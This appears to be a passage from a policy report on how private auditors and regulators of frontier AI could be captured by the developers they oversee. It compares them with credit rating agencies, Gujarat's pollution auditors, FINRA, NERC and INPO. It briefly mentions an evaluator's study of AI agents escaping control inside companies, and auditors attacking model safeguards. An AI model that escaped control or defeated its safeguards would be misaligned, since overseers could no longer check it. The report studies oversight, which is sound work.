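| Bottom bond of a pool | 62% | 49% |
| Middle bond of a pool | 0.9% | 10% |
| Top bond of a pool | Less than 0.001% | 0.9% |
| Top bond of the CDO | Almost 0% | 10% |

The total losses on the loans are the same in both columns. The shared slump shifts losses from the bottom bond to the ones that were supposed to be safe. It does the most damage to the CDO, whose top bond now has an expected loss 200 times the historical limit for AAA. The agencies assumed some correlation between defaults, but much less than there turned out to be. Their data came mostly from years without a nationwide fall in house prices.

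### Downgrades by the thousand

According to Insurance Journal's (2011) account of the Senate inquiry, the agencies kept giving top ratings to mortgage bonds for months after the housing market began to collapse. In July 2007 they began to downgrade hundreds of bonds, and later thousands. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that the downgrades led investors to sell assets that had lost investment-grade status and helped to destroy the market for these bonds. Its staff called the sudden mass downgrades, perhaps more than any other single event, the "immediate trigger" of the crisis. The underlying loans would have failed regardless of their ratings, so the downgrades mainly explain why the panic came so abruptly.

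Moody's and S&P eventually cut the vast majority of their AAA ratings on these securities to junk. Congress created the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission to investigate the crisis. *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis*, a preliminary report by the Commission's staff, describes how Moody's modeled mortgage bonds and collateralized debt obligations. In its final report in January 2011, the Commission counted nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities that Moody's had rated AAA from 2000 to 2007. Moody's later downgraded 83 percent of those it had rated AAA in 2006. It did not have a model designed for the combined risks of subprime loans, which went to borrowers with weak credit, until late 2006, after it had already rated nearly 19,000 subprime securities.

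Neither investigation could show from such totals whether the agencies had made honest mistakes or given their clients better ratings than they believed were deserved. John Griffin and Dragon Tang examined this question in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (2012) by comparing an agency's ratings with the output of its own model. They studied 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007. According to their working paper, the AAA portion was on average 12.1 percent larger than the model implied. The agency made the largest upward adjustments to CDOs for which the model allowed the least AAA.

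An adjustment could be legitimate if the analyst knew something the model left out. But Griffin and Tang could not explain the adjustments by the factors most likely to justify them, and the CDOs with larger adjustments were later downgraded more severely. The model's output would have been more accurate than the published ratings. Before April 2007, 91.2 percent of the AAA-rated CDOs met only the agency's default standard for AA, the next grade down.

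### What happened when Fitch grew

Before the crisis, many officials thought more competition would improve ratings. Becker and Milbourn tested this on corporate bonds from 1995 to 2006, when Fitch grew from a small agency into a serious rival to Moody's and S&P. Fitch's share of ratings in the typical industry rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third by 2007, but it grew much faster in some industries than in others. Becker and Milbourn could therefore compare how Moody's and S&P behaved where Fitch was strong and where it was weak.

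The two older agencies gave higher ratings where Fitch gained market share. An increase of 14 percentage points in Fitch's share (one standard deviation) was associated with a rating one step higher for about one firm in five. The estimate fell to one in nine after Becker and Milbourn controlled for each firm's finances and fixed characteristics. The ratings also became less informative. Companies that S&P rated as junk were 7.7 times as likely as investment-grade ones to default within three years where Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely where it was high.

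Because Fitch may have grown fastest in industries that were changing for other reasons, Becker and Milbourn checked whether its growth followed a boom in borrowing or occurred where defaults were harder to predict. They found no sign of either. However, *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015), a later study of the same market, reports no significant link between Fitch's share and inflated ratings after controlling for unobserved differences between industries. The effect of Fitch's growth on corporate bond ratings is therefore uncertain.

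Becker and Milbourn warn against applying their result directly to the crisis, because they did not study mortgage bonds or CDOs. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* covers CDOs and gives more direct evidence of competitive pressure. Agencies adjusted ratings upward when their competitor used more lenient assumptions. Investors paid extra for AAA tranches that both Moody's and S&P had rated, yet these defaulted more often than tranches rated by only one of them. The second rating did not protect investors as it should have, because the two agencies had not formed their opinions independently.

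### Conflicts, models and rules

Issuers had paid the agencies for more than 30 years, and ratings of ordinary companies held up much better in the crisis, so issuer payment cannot be the whole explanation for the failed mortgage ratings. The mortgage business was different because a small number of investment banks each brought in many deals. A manufacturer that sold bonds every few years had little power over S&P, but a bank that produced dozens of CDOs could take them all to another agency. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations listed pressure from investment banks and the agencies' drive for market share among the causes, along with inaccurate models and too few staff.

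There is also good evidence of honest error, because banks kept many of the AAA bonds they had created. By October 2008 Citigroup had written off about $34 billion on CDOs made largely of mortgage bonds, and Merrill Lynch about $26 billion. A bank that knew its bonds were worthless would have tried harder to sell them, although the bankers who arranged the deals had already collected their bonuses.

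The size of the errors also suggests that the models were badly wrong. Griffin and Tang found that most AAA-rated CDOs still met the AA standard in the agency's model. Without the upward adjustments, many CDOs would have been rated a step lower, but still far above the junk ratings that followed. Pressure from clients probably explains the adjustments, but mistaken assumptions about housing account for more of the losses.

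Commercial pressure may have kept the models bad, however. Frank Raiter, who ran S&P's mortgage ratings group until 2005, told the Senate that the first cause of the failure was the SEC's lack of oversight (Raiter 2010, *Written Statement of Frank L. Raiter*). He also said that his group had developed better models using data on many more loans, but that S&P had been slow to adopt them. An agency had little to gain by spending money on a model that would approve fewer deals. Raiter had left before the worst ratings and had reason to blame others, but the subcommittee's finding on resources supports him.

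Regulation increased the demand for high ratings. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations concluded that rules requiring banks, insurers and pension funds to hold highly rated assets had pressured agencies to inflate ratings. These rules also applied to corporate bonds, which did not fail on the same scale, so the rules alone cannot explain the difference. But they made the other two problems more dangerous, because an investor who needed an AAA rating to satisfy a regulator had less reason to ask whether the rating was right, and a wrong rating affected every institution under the rule.

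### The reforms of 2006 and 2010

The Credit Rating Agency Reform Act of 2006 replaced the informal system with set criteria for NRSROs, such as three years in business and references from large investors. It also let the SEC inspect the agencies, fine them and revoke their registration, but barred it from regulating the substance of ratings or the methods behind them. The SEC's rules took effect in June 2007, a month before the mass downgrades began.

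The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 created an office within the SEC that must examine every NRSRO each year. At least half of an agency's directors must be independent, its sales staff may not influence ratings, and it has to publish its past performance. The SEC can bar an agency from rating a type of bond that it consistently gets wrong. Congress also told federal agencies to remove credit ratings from their own rules, so that private agencies' ratings would no longer determine what a bank could own. The act left in place the ban on regulating rating methods. The Senate subcommittee wanted the SEC to rank the agencies by performance, according to The Bond Buyer, but the SEC has not done so.

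One Dodd-Frank reform failed within days. Issuers of mortgage and other asset-backed bonds had to include the bonds' ratings in their official sales documents. The act made rating agencies liable for errors in those documents, as accountants are, and Moody's, S&P and Fitch refused to let their ratings appear in them. Issuers could not sell bonds without the ratings, so the SEC suspended the requirement that same month and later extended the suspension indefinitely. A government has trouble imposing liability on private assessors if its own rules halt the market when the assessors refuse to work.

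Punishment was also slow. S&P agreed in 2015 to pay $1.375 billion to the federal government and a group of states over its pre-crisis ratings, and Moody's agreed to pay about $864 million in 2017. Both remain dominant, and together with Fitch they account for more than nine in ten outstanding ratings from SEC-registered agencies. Issuers still pay for most ratings.

The large agencies owe their position to market practice as well as law. The main bond indexes and many investors' own guidelines recognize only a few agencies, so issuers keep hiring them, as a commentary in Open Banker explains. When the Federal Reserve set up emergency programs to support corporate borrowing in the pandemic, it at first accepted ratings only from the established agencies, even though Congress wanted more competition.

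Supervision may have helped. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, a study of ratings of governments from 2000 to 2016, concludes that stronger regulatory pressure reduced agencies' tendency to inflate ratings to win business. But there are new doubts about ratings of private credit, meaning loans that investment funds make directly to companies. *The Rating Reforms Needed to Tackle Private Credit's Vulnerabilities* (Segram, July 2026) reports that the chairman of the Swiss bank UBS had accused the insurance industry of "ratings arbitrage" in these loans. State insurance regulators still use ratings to decide how much capital insurers need, because Dodd-Frank removed ratings only from federal rules.

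### What carries over to AI certifiers

Keller Scholl, an independent policy analyst who studied the economics of AI for his doctorate, thinks state-licensed AI verifiers would repeat the agencies' failure. In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, he describes a rating analyst who doubts that a deal deserves AAA and watches the bank take it to a more compliant agency. He argues that the agencies behaved sensibly from their own point of view, because refusing the rating would have immediately lost them market share, while the penalties came about a decade later and were too small to threaten them. He expects verifiers to apply the government's minimum standards and compete for AI developers on speed and cost.

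Scholl is criticizing Fathom's plan, in which a certificate brings protection from lawsuits. His argument applies less to SB 813 as California enacted it, because a favorable audit brings a developer almost no benefit that a lenient auditor could sell. It applies more to the FRONTIER Act, which would require the largest developers to retain a verifier, and to Hadfield and Clark's plan, which would require companies to buy regulatory services. Both would create demand for assessors by law, as the rules on ratings did for rating agencies. Unlike the 2006 act, both would let the government judge the assessors' work and revoke the licenses of those that fell short.

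Regulating frontier AI looks more like rating mortgage securities than rating corporate bonds. A private regulator would have only a handful of clients, and losing any of them would hurt its business. A closed model also resembles a CDO because outsiders cannot assess it without the developer's cooperation. Open-weight models are the exception, since anyone can test them and publish the results, as Moody's and S&P did with corporate bonds.

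Feedback would be even slower for AI certifiers than it was for rating agencies. Becker and Milbourn point out that agencies often rate a bond 10 or 20 years before it matures, so a bad rating can go unnoticed for a long time. Researchers could still study thousands of defaults and compare ratings with the prices investors paid. AI certifiers would have no such record of catastrophes and no market price for a model's safety.

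Wrong AI certificates would also harm different people than wrong credit ratings did. Investors lost money when a rating was wrong, so many of them wanted accurate ones. Scholl thinks some businesses that buy AI might prefer a model with a lenient certifier, because it would be more useful to them and others would bear some of the harm from an accident. If a wrongly certified model helped someone make a weapon, most of the people hurt would never have bought the model.

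An AI certifier can attack a model's safeguards and repeat the attack after the developer fixes them, whereas the rating agencies could not test in 2006 how a pool of mortgages would behave in a slump. The certifier's tests would still cover only some of what the model might do. Having several certifiers would help only if they used different methods, because models that passed the same tests could all have the same undetected weakness, much as the AAA bonds all depended on house prices.

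The agencies' history also supports a warning from Graham Steele of the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, that policymakers should not lock in a system that benefits a few incumbent companies and their investors at the public's expense. He means the AI industry, but a government can also entrench the assessors, as the SEC did by recognizing agencies that large investors already trusted. California's four criteria for IVOs concern skill and independence, so a new auditor could in principle qualify before it had any clients.

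## Who pays the private regulator and who chooses it

Even if a rating agency charged the same fee whatever rating it gave, it could lose the next mortgage deal for being strict, because the banks chose which agency to hire. Any private regulator whose clients can leave faces the same pressure to be lenient.

### When a false pass is profitable

Suppose an assessor finds that a client falls short of the standard and expects the client to leave if it fails. Passing the client anyway is profitable when

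F > p × C

F is the future profit the assessor expects from that client, p is the chance that someone exposes the false verdict, and C is what exposure would cost the assessor in lost business and penalties.

The table applies this to three assessors, using invented numbers. Each earns $20 million a year in profit, looks five years ahead, and has a 5 percent chance of being exposed. Exposure would cost it its whole business, worth $100 million over the five years.

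| | 200 clients | Five frontier developers | One frontier developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly profit from each client | $100,000 | $4 million | $20 million |
| F, profit at stake over five years | $500,000 | $20 million | $100 million |
| p × C, expected cost of exposure | $5 million | $5 million | $5 million |
| More profitable verdict on a weak client | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Chance of exposure at which the two verdicts pay equally | 0.5% | 20% | 100% |

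If an assessor's clients are equal in size, a client leaves when it fails an assessment, and exposure would end the assessor's business, then a false pass is profitable when the chance of exposure is less than one divided by the number of clients. An assessor with 200 clients would risk losing the other 199 to keep one, while an assessor with a single client has no others to lose. If three or four private regulators shared five frontier developers, most of them would have only one or two clients.

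Fines alone would not solve this. With a 5 percent chance of exposure, the assessor with five clients would stay honest only if exposure cost it more than $400 million, and the assessor with one client only if exposure cost it more than $2 billion. A firm that earns $20 million a year could not pay either sum.

More checking helps in some cases. If officials raised the chance of exposure to 30 percent, the expected cost would be $30 million, which would keep the assessor with five clients honest but not the one with a single client. The most direct remedy is to stop clients from choosing their assessor. If a client can't leave, a strict verdict costs the assessor nothing and F falls to zero.

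The inequality leaves out professional pride and honesty, so it probably overstates how often assessors would cheat. It also leaves out bribes and assessors who sincerely give a good client the benefit of the doubt.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on changing these incentives comes from *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), which reports a two-year experiment run with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, India.

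Gujarat's audits began with a 1995 lawsuit by farmers over industrial waste in an irrigation canal, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) by 3ie, a nonprofit that helped fund the experiment. The state's High Court responded by requiring heavily polluting plants to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visited three times, measured air and water pollution, and sent a report to the plant and the regulator.

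Auditors needed certification every two years and could lose it for false reports, and an audit firm could work for the same plant for no more than three years in a row. But the plant chose and paid the auditor, and auditors competed on price. Plants reported paying about $480 for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about $800, so some auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

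The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. Duflo and her colleagues randomly left about half of them in the old system and changed four things for the rest:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool of money raised for the study paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
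- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeated ones. The most accurate half of the auditors earned about $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter about $700.

Toward the end of the second year, the engineers also repeated readings at some plants in the old system without warning the plants' auditors. The auditors had reported that 93 percent of plants met the limit on particles in the air, but the engineers found 59 percent over it. The auditors had placed 73 percent of plants just below the limit, where a reading would attract little attention, but the engineers found only 19 percent there. Across all pollutants, the auditors falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as within the limit.

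The changes cut false reports of this kind by about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and these firms reported higher pollution at the plants under the new rules, so the improvement did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones. This finding is also evidence against the view, which Duflo and colleagues trace to earlier work in psychology, that auditors close to their clients cannot be impartial whatever their incentives. Some misreporting remained. Auditors under the new rules still placed 39 percent of plants just below the particle limit, compared with 14 percent in the repeated readings.

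About six months after the last audits, average pollution at plants in the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by J-PAL, the research network to which the economists belong, gives the reduction as 28 percent. Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution. It was also concentrated in the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. This is probably because honest reports led to punishment mainly when violations were extreme. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities in more than 70 percent of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 percent where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

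The estimate of the pollution effect is less secure than the one for false reports, because a few very dirty plants in the old system account for part of it. Limiting the influence of extreme readings reduces the effect to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues also can't say how much each of the four changes contributed, because they introduced them together. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus mattered. They argue that the four changes depend on one another. A plant could bribe an assigned auditor if nobody repeated the readings, and an auditor who faced checks but still needed to be rehired would benefit from a reputation for leniency.

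Gujarat kept only part of the package. The regulator approved the changes in 2012 but had to wait for the High Court. In 2015 it introduced software that assigns auditors at random, along with fixed fees that the plants pay. 3ie found that by 2019 the regulator was still reviewing reports in the office instead of repeating readings on site. Nobody has shown that the partial reform works as well as the full one. By Duflo and colleagues' reasoning, it should work less well because the regulator dropped the part that would expose a bribed auditor.

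Assigning auditors to AI developers would be harder. Gujarat had between 34 and 42 audit firms in the experiment, and a random choice means little if only two or three evaluators can do the work. An evaluator also needs time to learn a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year for complicated clients, such as companies whose accounts take a long time to understand. Checking evaluators' work would also be harder, because a second engineer can repeat a chimney smoke measurement, but a second team attacking a model may find a weakness that the first team honestly missed. A regulator could still compare evaluators over many tests, but would need more evidence before punishing one.

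Assigning auditors to firms also requires compelling the firms to be audited. Plants in Gujarat risked closure if they did not submit an audit, but about 30 percent did not submit one in each year of the experiment, some because they had closed or claimed to be exempt.

### The plan to assign credit ratings

In 2010 Congress considered a similar reform for credit ratings. Senator Al Franken proposed a board, supervised by the SEC, that would choose which agency gave the first rating to each new mortgage bond or similar security. The Senate adopted his amendment, but the final Dodd-Frank Act made it conditional. Chapman's *Franken Amendment (Section 939F)*, a law firm's summary, explains that the SEC had to study whether a public utility or an SRO could assign agencies, and then set up Franken's system unless it decided another would serve the public and investors better.

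The SEC's staff delivered the study, *Report to Congress on Assigned Credit Ratings* (2012), in December 2012, and the commissioners took no position on it. According to the law firm Orrick, the staff considered three options. The first was an assignment system. The second was to change an existing rule that requires issuers to share the data behind a rating with agencies they didn't hire, so that those agencies can publish their own ratings. The third was to pay agencies in ways that reward accuracy. The staff recommended a roundtable discussion. Inside Mortgage Finance's headline, *SEC Report Reveals Doubts About Franken Credit Rating Proposal, Wants More Study* (2012), is a fair summary. The SEC held the roundtable in 2013 and never adopted an assignment system.

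The law set no deadline for a rule and let the SEC judge whether one was necessary, which made inaction easy. Opponents also had serious objections. They argued that guaranteed work would remove an agency's reason to do better than its competitors, that investors might take a government assignment as an endorsement, and that an agency might know little about the kind of bond it was assigned to rate.

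The first objection is the strongest, and paying for accuracy, as Gujarat did, is one answer to it. A board could have given more work to the rating agencies whose ratings held up best, but it would have had to wait years for enough defaults to judge them. Gujarat's engineers could check a reading within weeks. A board for AI evaluators would have to rely on tests instead, such as having them examine models with planted flaws.

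The politics also differed, because in Gujarat the regulator, the auditors and the polluting plants all agreed that the old system didn't work, whereas the large rating agencies had a profitable business to defend.

### Who holds the leverage

A private regulator's independence depends on who could cut its income and how easily. Between them, the proposed AI regulators and the existing evaluators would draw or already draw on six sources of income.

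| Source of money | Who could cut it off | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Client fees | Each client, by hiring someone else | Lenient verdicts to keep clients |
| Membership dues | The members together, through the board and the agency that approves the budget | The largest members keep the budget small |
| Levy on computing power | The legislature and the supervising agency | Cloud companies that also have a stake in AI developers lobby against it |
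| Public money | The legislature, often every year | Budget cuts and political pressure |
| Philanthropy | A few large donors | Donors change priorities or have ties to AI companies |
| Pool with assigned auditors | Whoever makes the assignments | Favoritism, unless the choice is random |

Dues work well for FINRA partly because about 3,200 firms pay them and FINRA does not depend much on any one of them. If five AI developers paid in proportion to their revenue, one of them might provide half the budget. Compulsory membership would stop it from withholding the money, but its complaints about the cost would carry more weight than any one broker's do at FINRA.

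Thomas wants to avoid this by charging the companies that sell computing power, which would pass the cost on to everyone who buys it. No developer would then be the SRO's main source of money, and the levy would cover even foreign and open-weight models when they ran on American infrastructure. The law would set the rate as a share of spending on computing, with a minimum to protect the SRO from a hostile agency or industry and a maximum to limit its growth. If customers spent $200 billion a year on computing, a levy of 0.1 percent would raise $200 million, less than NERC and its regional bodies spend.

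The levy would only partly reduce the developers' leverage. Google sells computing power and builds frontier models, and Amazon and Microsoft, which also sell computing power, have large stakes in Anthropic and OpenAI. Developers that run their own data centers would pay nothing unless the law assigned a price to the computing power they supply to themselves. Still, the companies could influence the budget only by lobbying Congress or the agency, which is slower and more public than switching to another auditor.

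A levy settles who pays but not who chooses. In Thomas's plan, the SRO's own staff examine the developers, so developers can't pick their examiners. A system of competing auditors would also need someone other than the developers to assign them. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), a paper on AI auditing, recommends that a regulator or accreditation body choose the auditor, or that a central fund pay. It also proposes an oversight board that could discipline auditors, stop them from selling other services to the companies they audit, and decide whether to make companies change auditors regularly. Gujarat's experience suggests that regular changes would do little by themselves, because auditors still need a reputation that appeals to their next client. The state already had a three-year limit on how long an auditor could keep a client when 29 percent of readings were falsely reported as compliant.

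An assigned auditor that worries only about missing dangers has no reason to avoid failing safe models, since the developer can't switch to another auditor. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a structured process for correcting factual errors while preventing companies from influencing the conclusions.

### Where AI evaluators get their money

In 2026 METR, the best-known independent evaluator, takes no payment for its assessments. It is funded by donations from foundations and individuals, money from the UK AI Security Institute, and a small contract with the European AI Office. It says it has never accepted funding from AI companies, and it refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. Its founder, Beth Barnes, had earlier written in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that METR was open to gifts from individual employees of AI companies, as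 long as they weren't senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding.

But METR does depend on the companies for access. Developers let it use unreleased models and give it large amounts of free usage, which it needs for research and engineering as well as for its evaluations. Barnes listed free access as an example when she wrote that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives." The inequality applies even though no money changes hands, because F would include the value of the access. If a developer responded to a harsh report by ending that access, METR would lose much of what it needs to do its work.

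METR has no obvious way to force a developer to keep working with it. In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, an older statement, METR described its early tests with Anthropic and OpenAI as informal and said it had no formal commitments of access. According to its *Why donate?*, METR has since worked with more companies, and Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in its Frontier Risk Report, a pilot study of the danger that AI agents inside these companies could escape control. Joining the pilot does not oblige a company to join the next study.

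Outsiders also have trouble seeing how much a developer's wishes shape an evaluation. Brundage and colleagues report that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the results, and that they usually grant access through individual contracts whose terms rarely become public. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of secrecy for matters including unreleased models, relationships with AI companies and funding. METR promises to disclose in its reports any conflict of interest it can't remove, but readers have to rely on METR to identify the conflicts.

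A dispute over the research group Epoch AI shows why disclosure matters. In January 2025 Epoch acknowledged that OpenAI had funded its mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath, and had access to much of it. Epoch's agreement had kept it from revealing the partnership earlier, and some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about it. Nobody showed that OpenAI misused its access, but outsiders could hardly rule that out.

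Epoch AI now says it relies mainly on donors, and one of them dominates its list. Its *Support us* page records a gift of $22.7 million in October 2026 from Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder that had given $8.5 million in April 2025. Such a donor has as much leverage as a large client, although it usually isn't the one being evaluated. Donors can also have interests in the industry. Jaan Tallinn led an early investment round in Anthropic, and he is the main funder behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose recommendations have brought METR donations. This is a weaker conflict than a developer paying its own auditor, but it means that charitable money isn't automatically independent of the companies.

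Donations have worked for a few evaluators that choose their own projects. They would be a poor basis for a compulsory system, because every covered developer would need an assessment on a deadline whether or not donors were interested. Barnes has also said that fundraising limits METR's hiring, given the salaries AI companies pay. Brundage and colleagues want researchers to urgently explore alternatives to payment by the audited company. Their coauthors include staff of METR, Apollo and Fathom, which have a stake in a larger role for outside assessment.

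### What SB 813 leaves open

California allows an IVO to take money from the companies it audits. According to GovBuddy's copy of the law, the fee must be at "reasonable market rates," and neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the result. A developer therefore may not agree to pay only if the audit is favorable. Rating agencies accepted a similar limit in 2008, when New York's attorney general got them to charge for their work up front. Under that agreement, issuers could still choose the agency.

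SB 813 leaves developers the same freedom. Suppose Halden, the fictional developer, hires an IVO for a fixed $3 million and pays in advance. If the audit is harsh, Halden loses no money, but it can hire someone else the next year. If it does, the IVO loses $12 million in fees over the next four years, even though no one has broken the payment rule.

"Reasonable market rates" may not cover a good audit either. Gujarat's market rate was well below the cost of taking the measurements. The law's wording might stop a developer from overpaying a friendly auditor, but it sets no minimum for the work an audit should involve. It also doesn't specify how to determine a market rate when few firms do this kind of audit.

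The law's conflict-of-interest criterion doesn't limit how much of an IVO's income can come from one developer, and it doesn't specifically address free model access or separate consulting work. The annual report only has to describe changes in funding that bear on independence, so an IVO that had relied on a single developer from the beginning would have no change to report.

The Government Operations Agency could close some of these gaps in the rules it must finish by May 2027, since the law's criteria are only a minimum. It could cap the share of an IVO's income that comes from any one client, require multi-year contracts that developers can't cancel over a bad result, and make IVOs disclose free access. According to Mondaq, the companion law, AB 1405, requires auditors to keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years. Officials could use those records to repeat a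 sample of past audits, though neither law requires them to.

The agency has no clear power under SB 813 to assign auditors. Even if it had that power, a developer that disliked its assigned auditor could skip the audit.

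## Who sits on the board, and how industry can gain control

If developers can't choose or pay their assessors, they lose the most direct way to pressure a private regulator. They can still influence it through votes on its board or its rules, jobs for its staff, the information they give it, and the threshold that decides which companies it covers.

### Votes, jobs, information and thresholds

The National Fire Protection Association, a private body, writes a model electrical code that many American states and cities adopt as law. In 1980 its members were to vote on allowing plastic pipes for electrical wiring, which would compete with steel ones. Steel interests recruited 230 people to join the association and attend the meeting, where group leaders with walkie-talkies told them how to vote. The proposal lost 394 to 390. The association found that the steel side had gotten around its rules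 without breaking them. In 1988, in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head*, the Supreme Court ruled that one of the steel companies had no immunity from an antitrust suit over the vote.

The hope of a future job in industry can make staff more lenient or more aggressive. Jess Cornaggia, Kimberly Cornaggia and Han Xia found in *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (2016) that credit analysts who went to work for a company they rated had inflated its ratings before they moved. But Ed deHaan and colleagues (2015) mostly found that SEC trial lawyers who left for private law firms had pursued their cases harder, apparently to show their skills. The evidence was more mixed for lawyers in Washington. An AI examiner also shows her skill when she finds a striking flaw, but with only about five developers to work for, she may not want to anger one of them.

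Regulators also depend on companies for facts. Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its pilots had deceived the Federal Aviation Administration about a flight-control system on the 737 MAX. The agency left the system out of its report on pilot training, and two crashes of the plane later killed 346 people. A company can influence a regulator without lying. If Halden, the fictional developer, lent a researcher to the committee that writes tests, she could argue for the tests that Halden's model passes and never mention the ones it fails.

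A threshold can burden rivals because compliance costs don't shrink with a company's size. Rules that cost every covered developer $20 million a year would take 0.1 percent of the revenue of a company earning $20 billion, but 10 percent for one earning $200 million. Thomas answers that the cost is small next to what any frontier developer spends on computing power, and he wants startups inside the SRO so that they have a say. This is a good answer about fees, but a rule's content can do more damage than its cost. For example, a company that sells access to a closed model could easily obey a rule to monitor all use, while one that lets anyone download its model could not.

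### Three ways to build a board

Thomas reports that FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from industry, the same numbers as in an earlier FINRA announcement. FINRA's board page now lists 11 public governors, 10 from industry, and the chief executive. Public governors therefore hold half of the 22 seats and need the chief executive's vote for a majority if the industry governors all oppose them. The board can have up to 25 members, according to FINRA's *Election Notice* (2026), and any added seats would go to public governors.

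| | FINRA | NERC | Thomas's AI body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry seats | 10 of 22 | None | Two or three fewer than the independent seats |
| Who counts as independent | Someone with no material business relationship with a broker-dealer or an SRO | Someone who does not work for a member or another company with a financial stake in the board's decisions, and has no other tie that would interfere with their judgment | Thomas cites FINRA's definition |
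| Who chooses the independent members | The board, from a nominating committee's candidates | A committee of members' representatives | Industry and independent governors, each group by majority, with a veto for the supervising agency |
| Length of term | Three years | Three years | More than four years |

FINRA's definition of a public governor depends mainly on current ties to the industry, so people who have spent their careers in it can fill public seats. The public governors include a retired chief information officer of Morgan Stanley and a former chief financial officer of the investment bank Piper Sandler. Two others used to run the SEC division that oversees trading. The board's chair is an industry governor from the brokerage Raymond James. Public governors with this kind of experience know where to look for problems, but they may also see the business much as their former colleagues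 do. In their Council on Foreign Relations article, Nguyen and his colleagues report a concern about "composition drift," in which public members' changing conflicts of interest slowly move a board away from public priorities.

NERC bars current industry executives from its board. A NERC agenda lists 11 trustees and the chief executive as of mid-2026. They include former utility heads, such as Jim Piro, who once ran Portland General Electric. The law that created NERC's role requires it to be independent of the companies that run the grid and to give those companies and others fair representation in choosing its directors. Industry exerts its influence through the committee that elects the trustees and by voting on standards.

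Thomas would let developers elect the industry governors together, because a board with one seat per firm would be too big and would make it easier for a company to push rules that favored it. Technical staff would draft the rules, and the board would approve them and hear disputes. He therefore wants governors with the judgment of an activist investor, while Hassabis has in mind winners of the Turing Award, the top prize in computer science.

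Suppose such a board had seven independent governors and five from industry. Three industry governors could block any candidate for an independent seat. Thomas wants this double approval so that the industry respects the independent governors, but it also lets developers reject anyone they expect to be tough. If two independent seats stayed empty, the independent governors would lose their majority. FINRA's elected governors stay on until someone replaces them, and a similar rule would help. However, a group that liked the current governor could keep blocking successors.

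Research on ordinary companies gives little reason to rely on independent directors alone. Sanjai Bhagat and Bernard Black (2002) found that large American companies with more independent boards did not perform better. Ran Duchin, John Matsusaka and Oguzhan Ozbas (2010) found that outside directors improved performance where information about the company was easy to get and hurt it where information was hard to get. Formally independent directors can also have personal ties to the chief executive. Byoung-Hyoun Hwang and Seoyoung Kim (2009) found that 87 percent of boards at large companies were independent by the usual definition, but only 62 percent were when they also counted social ties such as a shared school or hometown. Boards that were independent by both measures paid their chief executives less.

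These studies measure outcomes such as profits and pay, not public safety. Still, outside governors would find it hard to learn about closed AI models, so the result on information costs suggests they would need inspectors who report to them and do not rely on developers' accounts.

### A board that politicians control

A board that is independent of industry can still be controlled by the party in power. Thomas argues that since the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, which lets the president fire the leaders of independent agencies at will, any supervising agency will follow the White House. He therefore relies on the SRO's own nonprofit board for independence. Its members would serve staggered terms longer than a president's, and only the board could remove them.

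The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a private nonprofit that Congress created in 2002 to regulate auditors, lacks this protection because the SEC appoints its members. The SEC replaced the whole board in late 2017 and removed its chairman in 2021, each time within a year of a change of president. In 2025 another chair resigned at the SEC chairman's request. Thomas's design would prevent the supervising agency from forcing out members this way, but nobody outside the board could remove a governor who turned out to be incompetent or too close to a developer. The agency could also veto candidates until the independent governors and the industry settled on one it liked.

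### Nuclear plants that inspect one another

If outsiders struggle to judge a model, rival developers might do it better. The strongest precedent for this kind of peer review is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which American utilities founded in December 1979, nine months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. Its board consists mainly of utility chief executives, so the industry formally has more control over it than it would have over any of the AI bodies above.

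*Changing Business as Usual* (2011), a chapter of the national commission's report on the BP oil spill, describes how the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) inspected nuclear plants at the time. Every two years, a team of about 20 people inspected each of the 66 nuclear sites in the US. About a third of the team were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and a third came from other utilities for that one inspection. They spent two weeks studying data from the site, two weeks at the plant, and another week or two writing and reviewing the report.

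Once a year, INPO's president gathered the chief executives of all 26 utilities in a private room and showed them every site's grade, from 1 (best) to 5. An executive whose site got a 4 had to explain it on the spot. A 5 meant the plant would shut down, but no site had received one since the late 1980s. At dinner, INPO publicly congratulated only the plants with a 1. Michael Morris, then chairman of American Electric Power, told Claims Journal (2010) that the involvement of chief executives was the key to INPO's success. He said he always knew what was going on at his company's nuclear plant but knew less about its coal plants.

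Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which the utilities own together, also charged lower premiums to sites with better INPO grades. No utility had ever left INPO, and one that did would have had to show the insurer that it had equivalent oversight and might have lost its coverage.

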